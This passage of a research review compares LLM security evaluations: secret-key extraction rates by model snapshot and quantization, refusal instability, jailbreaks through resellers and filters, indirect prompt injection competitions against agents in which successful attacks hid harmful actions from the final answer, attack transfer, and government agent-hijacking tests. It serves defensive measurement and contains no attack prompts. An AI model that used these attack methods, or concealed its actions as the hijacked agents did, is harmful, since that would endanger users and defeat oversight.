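The test can detect differences only on the prompts it includes, so a test with Wikipedia paragraphs will miss a host's filter that blocks only questions about weapons. Auditors could run the test on harmful requests instead, but a failed test would still show only that the answers were worded differently. To learn whether security differs, they have to attack both endpoints and judge the answers.

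### Snapshots and quantization under attack

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how the attack success rate changes with a model's snapshot and numerical precision. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the answer, so they did not need a language model to judge the results.

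| OpenAI model | Snapshot | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106 | 4.63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0125 | 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 0314 | 9.56% |
| GPT-4 | 0613 | 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1106-preview | 1.81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0125-preview | 2.13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024-04-09 | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-05-13 | 1.01% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-08-06 | 0.10% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-11-20 | 0.20% |

The success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo more than tripled from one snapshot to the next. The 1106 version was more resistant than both GPT-4 snapshots, but the 0125 version was less resistant than both. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and "GPT-4" could therefore have reported either order, depending on which GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot it tested, and many papers leave out such details (see the section on surveys).

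The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences are less certain. With 1,000 attempts, chance alone could explain the 1.5-point gap between the two GPT-4 snapshots. The rates for the last two GPT-4o snapshots correspond to one and two successes, respectively. The 11-point gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo is far too large to be due to chance. All these snapshots are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

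In another test, Evertz and colleagues used three OpenAI snapshots to detect hateful posts. The 0613 snapshot of GPT-4 detected 82% of them, the 0125 preview of GPT-4 Turbo 41%, and a GPT-4.1 snapshot 62%. An update to such a model could therefore change results for researchers who use it as a judge, or for hosts who use it as a filter, even if the system under attack stayed the same.

#### Numerical precision

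The team ran the same secret-key test on three open models at different levels of quantization. For two of them, it used versions from both Ollama, the program that Nguyen and colleagues also used, and TheBloke, a publisher of quantized models. The table leaves out the results for 5 and 6 bits.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 40.95% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
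| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 70.41% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 8.05% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 17.35% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 22.59% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that models with 2-bit and 3-bit weights appear more vulnerable. This fits their results for CodeLlama and for Llama 3.1 at 2 bits, but Ollama's Llama 2 leaked the key least often at 2 bits. Quantization also does not always make a model more vulnerable, since attacks on the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 succeeded less than half as often as attacks on the original.

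Versions of a model quantized to the same number of bits can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. At 8 bits, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time on Ollama's CodeLlama and 63% on TheBloke's, although the two unquantized versions differed by only about 1 point. The difference at 8 bits must come from something else, perhaps the quantization method or the way each package formats a conversation. A customer who is told only that a host serves an 8-bit model therefore cannot tell which result is the better guide.

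The team ran these models itself and did not test any company's hosted versions. The experiment shows that a change hosts may make to save money can affect security, but not that the 11 endpoints in the 2024 audit had become easier to attack.

### The same model from one run to the next

Before researchers attribute a difference to the host, they need to know how much one model varies by itself. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to each of four small open models. Larsen ran each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words) at each temperature. This gave 20 answers per request and model, or 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

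Larsen measures stability by the share of the 20 answers with the most common label:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20

If a model refuses a request 15 times, partly complies 3 times and fully complies twice, the index is 15/20 = 0.75. Larsen counts a request as unstable if its index is below 0.8. The table also shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once, which includes requests where 19 of the 20 answers agreed.

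| Model | Unstable requests | At least one change in 20 answers | Change among 5 seeds, temperature 0 | Change among 5 seeds, temperature 1 | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.7% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11.8% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |

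Larsen calls the 6.7% to 12.0% in the first column highly unstable. A model that always complied would have a perfect stability index, so a high index does not show that a model is safe. Gemma was the most stable of the four models and refused least often.

The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A rule for copyrighted text is harder to define than one for self-harm, so a test set with many copyright requests will make a model look less stable.

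Part of the measured instability comes from the judge, Claude, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. In theory a model at temperature 0 always picks the most likely word, so each request should produce the same text with all five seeds. Llama gave identical texts for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 were judging errors on identical texts, and there may have been more among the texts that differed slightly. When Larsen kept only the answers on which Claude and a second judge agreed, the share of requests with a change fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models whose answers both judges had labelled, though no person checked the labels.

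#### What instability means for a comparison

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a serious problem for claims about a single request. If a researcher sends a request once to each of two hosts and only one refuses, the hosts may still be identical.

Average rates are much steadier, because the changes partly cancel out. Suppose that for 88 of the 876 requests, about 10%, a coin toss decides whether the model's answer is harmful, and that the outcomes for the other requests never change. The number of harmful answers then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(88 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.7, or about 0.5% of all requests. This variation could explain a 1-point gap between two hosts, but it is far too small to explain an 11-point gap like the one between the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots.

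Two hosts may also run the same model at different temperatures. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends more samples at higher temperatures. Larsen tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on a single kind of hardware. Large commercial models may be more or less consistent, and jailbreak prompts may produce a different pattern from plain requests.

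### Jailbreaks through official and unofficial hosts

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured security directly across hosts. They studied unofficial resellers, which claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often for customers in countries without official service. They found 17 resellers in the code of 187 research papers and tested three, which they call A, E and H.

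The team sent harmful requests from two public collections to the official endpoints and the resellers, using the same four attacks. GPT-4o mini scored how harmful the answers were. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the clearest difference. Under an attack that disguises a request by reversing its text, the official endpoint averaged 0.90 on one collection, while the three resellers averaged about 0.67 or 0.68. On the other collection, the official endpoint averaged 0.95 and the resellers about 0.82. Testing Gemini through these resellers would have underestimated how vulnerable the official service was.

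The other differences were smaller. Under one attack, Reseller A's score for GPT-5 mini was 0.04 and the official endpoint's was 0.02, both close to zero. For DeepSeek-Chat, the resellers were sometimes slightly more harmful than the official endpoint and sometimes slightly less.

Zhang and colleagues also used two methods to try to identify the models behind the resellers. LLMmap sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The other method was the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, although the security results differed most for that model. It identified DeepSeek-Chat at reseller H as Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model from Google, yet the harmfulness scores were close to the official ones. The model LLMmap identified was therefore a poor predictor of how the endpoint responded to attacks.

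The two-sample test was no better as a measure of security. On the harmful requests, it found a difference for Gemini at all three resellers, but it also found one for DeepSeek-Chat at A and H. In a trial with known substitutions, LLMmap missed 5% of them and the two-sample test missed 18.67%.

Nobody outside the resellers knows why Gemini behaved differently. Its accuracy on medical exam questions also fell, from 84% at the official endpoint to about 37% at the resellers. A model has to decode reversed text before it can give a harmful answer, so the lower harmfulness may reflect lost ability rather than better protection. A reseller might have switched off the model's reasoning or cut its answers short. The results cover only three unofficial resellers and should not be extended to companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, which host models openly.

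### Filters around the model

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model, as the perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* illustrated. Researchers comparing hosts therefore need to know whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts system-level refusals, where the system returns an error or nothing, separately from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it can't help. GPT-5 produced harmless results more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because of refusals. None of the open models tested showed signs of a working filter, so results for open models run without added protection do not predict how those models will behave at a host that has installed a filter.

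*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about biological research and found that nearly all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. It concludes that differences in refusals are best understood as properties of the access path, meaning everything between the customer and the model, and not of the weights. If that is right, the same Claude model could refuse different questions at another host. The effects of the access path and the weights are harder to tell apart when a vendor returns refusals as ordinary text.

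#### Attacks with and without a filter

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often jailbreaks worked on several models without an added filter, and how often six filters detected them. A filter could check the request, the answer or both. The table shows some results for GPT-4 Turbo with OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard filter.

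| Attack | Success without an added filter | Undetected by OpenAI's filter | Undetected by LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 66% | 38% | 21% |
| CodeChameleon | 54% | 47% | 21% |
| Crescendo | 32% | 22% | 4% |

Adaptive was by far the most successful of the four attacks when no filter was used, but both filters caught every instance of it. CodeChameleon and TAP would therefore have been greater threats than Adaptive to a host that added either filter. The ranking of attacks on an unfiltered model may be of little use to customers of a filtered service.

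The last two columns are not success rates for the filtered service. They count every attempt that the filter missed, including those to which the model gave a harmless answer. If a is the success rate without the filter and u the undetected share, the success rate S with the filter must lie in the range

max(0, a + u − 1) ≤ S ≤ min(a, u)

For CodeChameleon with OpenAI's filter, this gives a range of 1% to 47%. Where S falls in that range depends on whether the filter tends to miss the attempts that succeed or the ones that fail. Xin and colleagues could have narrowed the range by reporting how many attempts were both successful and undetected.

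A high detection rate can also be misleading. A filter called PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but in a separate test it flagged all of the harmless requests too, while LlamaGuard flagged only 6% of them. The attackers in the experiment were not trying to evade these particular filters, and attackers who tried might succeed more often. The researchers added the filters themselves, so the experiment does not measure the filters that commercial hosts use.

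When a filtered service refuses nearly every harmful request, the filter may be responsible for few of those refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by itself and 95 with a filter in front of it. The filter adds 5 refusals, even if it flagged all 95. On another model that refuses only 20 by itself, the same filter might add 75. *0%, 45%, or 99%* addresses this problem by testing models with and without added defences. It includes three open models that the researchers ran themselves, because a vendor's hidden moderation could otherwise explain some of the refusals. A vendor's customers can rarely make this comparison because they usually cannot switch off the vendor's filter.

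Filters can be inconsistent too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sent each plain harmful request to each model ten times and recorded how often the interface blocked it before the model could answer. The interfaces blocked most of the requests about biological weapons and similar dangers, but sometimes blocked a request on one attempt and let it through on another. A researcher who sends each request only once could therefore find a difference between two hosts that use the same model and filter.

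## Tests of language models and agents across vendors

Customers often have to choose between different models as well as between hosts of the same one. Researchers have compared models from many vendors in three ways. Some use a fixed benchmark, sending every model the same requests. Others run public competitions and pay outsiders to find attacks that work. Government testers use known attacks and develop new ones for a particular model.

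Two recent benchmark studies differ mainly in how the researchers accessed the models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open models on their own machines for *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, while Contreras (2025) tested commercial models over the internet for *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*. The security company Gray Swan hosted the two largest competitions for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later one.

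The government tests come from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. They include a January 2025 study of hijacked agents (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*) and a 2026 report on a Chinese model (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*).

| Study | Systems | Attempts | Judge | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 open models | One answer per prompt | Two language models | Downloaded weights, temperature 0 |
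| Contreras | 20 commercial models | One answer to each of 226 prompts | A language model, checked by a person on 5% of answers | Online interfaces, default settings |
| Zou and colleagues | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 1.8 million in total | AI systems, with human experts for appeals | Agents with simulated tools |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | About 272,000 in total | Automatic checks of the agent's actions and a language model | Vendors' filters off, reasoning off for most models |
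| CAISI, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 or 25 per attack | Whether the agent completed the attacker's task | Agents with simulated tools |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and several other models | Best of 31 public attacks, then an automated search for new ones | Whether the agent completed the attacker's task | Chinese models on CAISI's servers, US models through online interfaces |

The last row describes only the agent-hijacking part of the GLM-5.2 report.

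### Behaviour within model families

If models from the same developer behave alike, a finding about one version is useful evidence about the next. Al Hasan and Biswas tested whether they do, using four public benchmarks and more than 7.1 million answers. They measured how often a model refused a harmless request and how often it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request.

How often models refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often they gave harmful answers to harmful ones (correlation −0.03), so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe. On the OR-Bench benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful ones.

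Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that both rates are more stable within model families than across them, but their detailed results support this for only some models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, ToxiGen | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmful requests answered harmfully, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.62% | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | 3.67% | 0.46% |
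| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99% | 0.26% | 4.36% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.24% | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.67% | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.32% | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.43% | 0.32% | 0.00% |

The Qwen models refused similar shares of harmless requests on ToxiGen, a collection of text about demographic groups, while the Llama models' refusal rate more than doubled from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and then halved. Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer harmless requests on ToxiGen than any of the Qwen models, and it answered more harmful requests on OR-Bench than any of the smaller Llamas. Tests of only the smaller Llamas would have been a poor guide to the large one's behavior.

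The statistical evidence is also weak. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the families with an analysis of variance, which checks whether groups differ more than the variation within each group would predict. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the families were alike, was 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The refusal test used only six numbers, since the ToxiGen rates of the three small Llamas and the three small Qwens reproduce the published result.

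Contreras's safety scores, where higher means safer answers, offer some independent support. The two Claude models scored within 0.2 points of each other, the two Mistral models within 0.6 and the three GPT-4.1 models within 2.4, while scores across all models spanned 34 points. Amazon's three Nova models were up to 8.2 points apart. The score of a related model of similar size therefore seems a reasonable first guess for an untested model, but it can be far off when the size or the training changes.

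The evidence on harmful answers is weaker than the evidence on refusals, partly because the judges disagreed more about harmful answers. One judge classed Llama 3.1 8B's answers as harmful for 0.11% of the harmful ToxiGen requests, and the other did so for 1.12%.

### Why a 34-point gap was not statistically significant

Contreras wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as misinformation and privacy, and had software generate 25 prompts for each. After removing 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, Contreras calculated each model's share of safe answers under each policy and averaged the ten shares. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest average, 86.2%, and Cohere's Command R had the lowest, 52.4%. Contreras works for Aymara, the startup that developed the test software.

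The 20 models differed overall in an analysis of variance (p = 0.04). But when Contreras compared them in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, no pair differed significantly.

The explanation lies in statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. The analysis treated each model as having ten results, one per domain, and these varied widely. Pooling the published figures gives a standard deviation of about 25 points within a model. If s is that standard deviation and n the number of results per model, the standard error of the gap between two averages is

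SE = s · √(2/n) = 25 · √(2/10) ≈ 11 points

The 34-point gap is about three standard errors, which would be significant if Contreras had planned to compare only those two models. But 20 models form 190 pairs, and among that many pairs a few large gaps will appear by chance. Correcting for this raises the gap needed for significance to about 40 points, so the test had little power to detect even a 30-point difference.

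Contreras attributes the result to having only ten evaluations per model. That is right, but the choice of analysis also reduced statistical power. Most of the spread within a model came from the domains, since nearly all models did well on misinformation (95.7% on average) and badly on privacy and impersonation (24.3%). Every model faced the same domains, so comparing models within each domain removes this source of variation. The published figures imply a remaining standard deviation of about 13 points, which lowers the gap needed for significance to about 21 points. By this calculation, the difference between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R is significant. The calculation assumes a similar spread in every domain, which is only roughly true.

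Even this analysis cannot separate the models at the top. The first six lie within 3.1 points of each other, so their order means almost nothing. A standard approximation shows how many prompts a researcher would need to separate two such models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d between two rates near p, at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

N ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.85 and d = 0.03, this gives about 2,300 prompts per model, ten times as many as Contreras used. About 30 would be enough for a gap of 34 points around an average of 69%. Sending both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, while comparing many pairs of models increases it.

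A customer concerned mainly with, for example, election law would still learn little from more prompts in the same ten domains. To support a claim about safety in general, researchers need to test more domains.

The lack of a significant difference is also not evidence that Command R is as safe as Claude Haiku 3.5, because the test was weak and could have missed a real difference.

### Two public competitions

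Competitions produce far more data than benchmarks, but the organizers have less control over who attacks what. In the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes in March and April 2025. In one scenario, a medical clerk agent was allowed to show patients only their own records, and participants had to make it reveal someone else's. They could write to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent would read.

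Participants made all 22 models violate every type of rule the organizers targeted. Attacks through hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. A study that tested only direct attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk to agents that read outside material.

The published average success rate for all attacks is 12.7%, but about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The rates probably differ because Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, which may contain several attempts.

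The later competition took place in late 2025 and covered only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues calculated success rates as a share of all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are not comparable with those of the earlier competition, because both the definition of success and the denominator changed.

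The comparison between models in the later competition also depends on the measure. The attack success rate was 17 times as high against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked was less than three times as high (37 of 37 compared with 13 of 37). The success rate is more useful for judging the risk from many ordinary attacks, and the number of scenarios for judging the risk from one persistent attacker. Participants also made more attempts on Gemini, about 19,600 compared with 12,000, which gave them more chances to break each scenario.

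The results also depended on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.5 failed more often when it operated a computer through screenshots (1.1%) than when it used text-based tools (0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use), even though they call Claude Opus 4.5 the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting.

#### How certain the competition rankings are

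With 12,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% has a standard error of only 0.06 points if the attempts are independent. They were not, because participants reused attacks that had worked before, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. If each participant makes m attempts and the outcomes of one person's attempts have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

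About 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models, so each person who attacked Claude Opus 4.5 would have made roughly 80 attempts on average. Even a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same person would multiply the variance by five and more than double the standard error. With errors of that size, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) would not be reliable, but the difference between either of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be clear.

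The organizers hid the models' names so that participants could not single out a vendor they disliked. But Anthropic, whose models came out best, proposed the competition and advised on its design and on the paper. OpenAI and Meta also contributed. The ranking may still be right, but it would be more convincing if people without ties to the vendors reproduced it.

The ranking also applies to models rather than finished products. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models, and they disabled reasoning for most models that offered it. They also showed participants the conversation where the attack would be inserted, which a real attacker would rarely see. They therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice.

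### How far attacks carried over between models

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by selecting 2,679 successful attacks and trying them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks found on robust models worked on many models, but those found on weak models rarely worked on robust ones.

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
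| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The direction of the effect makes sense if every attack has a strength, every model has a resistance, and an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that works on the most resistant model will then work on all the others, while one that works on the least resistant model may be too weak for any other.

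The simple model predicts that attacks from Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed every time on the other models, but they succeeded only 44% to 81% of the time. Part of the shortfall is due to chance, since many attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the model they had originally fooled. The right baseline for transfer rates is therefore the success rate of such repeats, not 100%. Differences in the models' weaknesses may explain another part of the shortfall. The evidence is limited because participants found few attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and the team could rerun only 44 of them. For a measured rate of 44%, a sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 59%, even if the attacks are independent.

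Zou and colleagues also found that attacks on robust models transferred best in the earlier competition. Attacks transferred well between models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One attack template worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command R.

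Some attack templates worked across models and tasks with only small changes in wording. In the later competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A single participant wrote all of them, so they are closer to one discovery than to 63. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues note that this may have inflated the transfer rates.

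CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, emphasizes the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. For the customer of an untested vendor, an attack that works on the most robust model available is therefore a strong warning, while one that works on a weak model is a weaker warning. If the attack on the weak model then fails on the customer's own model, that is little reassurance.

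Models can also rank differently in vulnerability when tested with transferred attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the transfer test the selected attacks succeeded more often on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

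The newer Gemini 3 Pro had a transfer rate of only 16%. It may well be more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison favours it, because participants had designed some of the selected attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody had yet developed any for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Whether size or capability predicts resistance

In both competitions, attack success rates were not strongly related to models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. These results give customers little reason to expect a larger or more capable model to be harder to attack.

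Zou and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, without a comparable gain in robustness. In the later competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

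The correlation between capability and attack success in the later competition was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. The examples make this plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because it is based on only 13 models. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with both a strong protective effect of capability and no effect.

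This is the same statistical power problem as in Contreras's ranking. The 272,000 attempts make the rate for each model more precise, but testing a claim about what makes models robust requires more models. The 13 models also come from a handful of developers, and models from the same developer tend to be similar, so there are fewer than 13 independent cases.

The pattern looked clearer within the Claude family, where Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than the smaller Haiku 4.5. But a comparison of three models that also differ in training and reasoning settings cannot show that size was the cause, particularly when the results for Sonnet and Haiku are hard to tell apart.

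Extra reasoning before an answer had no consistent effect either. In the earlier competition, it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. In the later transfer test, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

In January 2025, CAISI showed how much a security result depends on when the attacks were developed. It tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. That version resisted earlier attacks much better than the previous one did, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

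Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of office tasks and measured them on another, so the increase does not merely reflect tailoring to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo environments.

The attacks therefore generalized across tasks, but only one model was tested. Nobody had put the same effort into attacking Claude's competitors, so the 81% figure cannot be used to judge whether Claude was weaker than they were. The result does show that a low success rate with old attacks can give false reassurance.

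CAISI also tried five harmful tasks repeatedly. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the attacker had 25 attempts. In about a fifth of cases, all 25 attempts failed, which would almost never happen if each attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success. As in the Llama 2 experiments, the average for a single attempt was a poor predictor of the result of repeated attempts.

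The average also combined five tasks that differed in harm, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program and stealing files for ransom. A vendor could therefore have a lower average than a competitor and still be worse at preventing the most damaging actions.

By July 2026, CAISI was using old and new attacks to compare several vendors. For each model, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack on a second set. This is fairer than using a single attack for all models, because a real attacker would also choose whichever works best. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

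An automated system then searched for new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open models but fewer than the closed US models. Testing with public attacks alone would have made GLM-5.2 look completely safe. The second test covered only one harmful task and one way of delivering the attack, with only five runs per model.

A good result on one kind of request did not carry over to another. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten agentic tasks that involved developing an exploit step by step.

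### Downloaded weights and vendors' own services

CAISI's best-known comparison, published in September 2025, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged behind in security, performance and cost.

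BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that malicious instructions were 12 times as likely to hijack agents based on R1-0528 as agents based on the US models. It also reports that in jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The hijacking figure is only a ratio, so the underlying rates could be 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%.

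What these figures mean for a customer depends on whether CAISI ran DeepSeek's models itself or used DeepSeek's own service. Both were possible because DeepSeek publishes its weights. CAISI's later reports suggest, but do not prove, that it ran the models itself in 2025, because they describe doing so for newer Chinese models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud computers, and for the GLM-5.2 report it used neither the Chinese vendors' own interfaces nor those of other hosts. In that report, CAISI warns that tests of those interfaces could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

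If CAISI tested downloaded weights in 2025, the 94% figure is good evidence about a company that runs the same model itself without added protection. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own service, which may filter requests or give the model different standing instructions. It is also weak evidence about other hosts, for the reasons given in the previous section. Other hosts are more likely to share the weakness than the 94% rate, because they all start with the same model and have to add something to protect it.

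Differences in filtering further complicate the comparison between countries. According to the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran the US models in its security tests with the filters of their public versions, but ran the Chinese weights without any filters their vendors might add. This is a fair comparison for a customer choosing between a US vendor's service and a Chinese model on the customer's own servers. It does not isolate the models, because some of the US advantage may come from filters, and it does not compare the vendors' services.

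To match the Chinese service, CAISI used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, because the developer, Z.ai, appeared to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on science and mathematics questions. This confirms that the model worked properly, but those scores don't measure security. Two 8-bit versions of the same model can differ greatly under attack, as Evertz and colleagues found with CodeLlama.

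#### When the tested configuration is not the released one

The tested version of a model can also differ from the public one. To measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, CAISI switched off the surrounding filters that are on in the public versions. With the filters off, GPT-5.5 completed 40.7% of the possible steps in a test of exploit development, and GLM-5.2 completed 21.4%.

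These scores are appropriate for estimating what a model could do if its filters failed, but they do not show which service would help an attacker more. Although GPT-5.5 was the more capable model, an attacker using the public version would face its filters, while GLM-5.2 never refused in the exploit tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards. GLM-5.2 could therefore help an attacker more despite being less capable. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 can also remove its trained refusals, so CAISI regards its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

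According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its indirect-injection competition several times up to August 2026. Gray Swan has since started a more realistic test, a three-week bug bounty that pays participants for attacks on agents running in their production software. Such a test can find weaknesses in the product customers use, but their causes are harder to identify because the model, the filters and the agent software all differ between vendors.

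## Reports of flaws in the platform software

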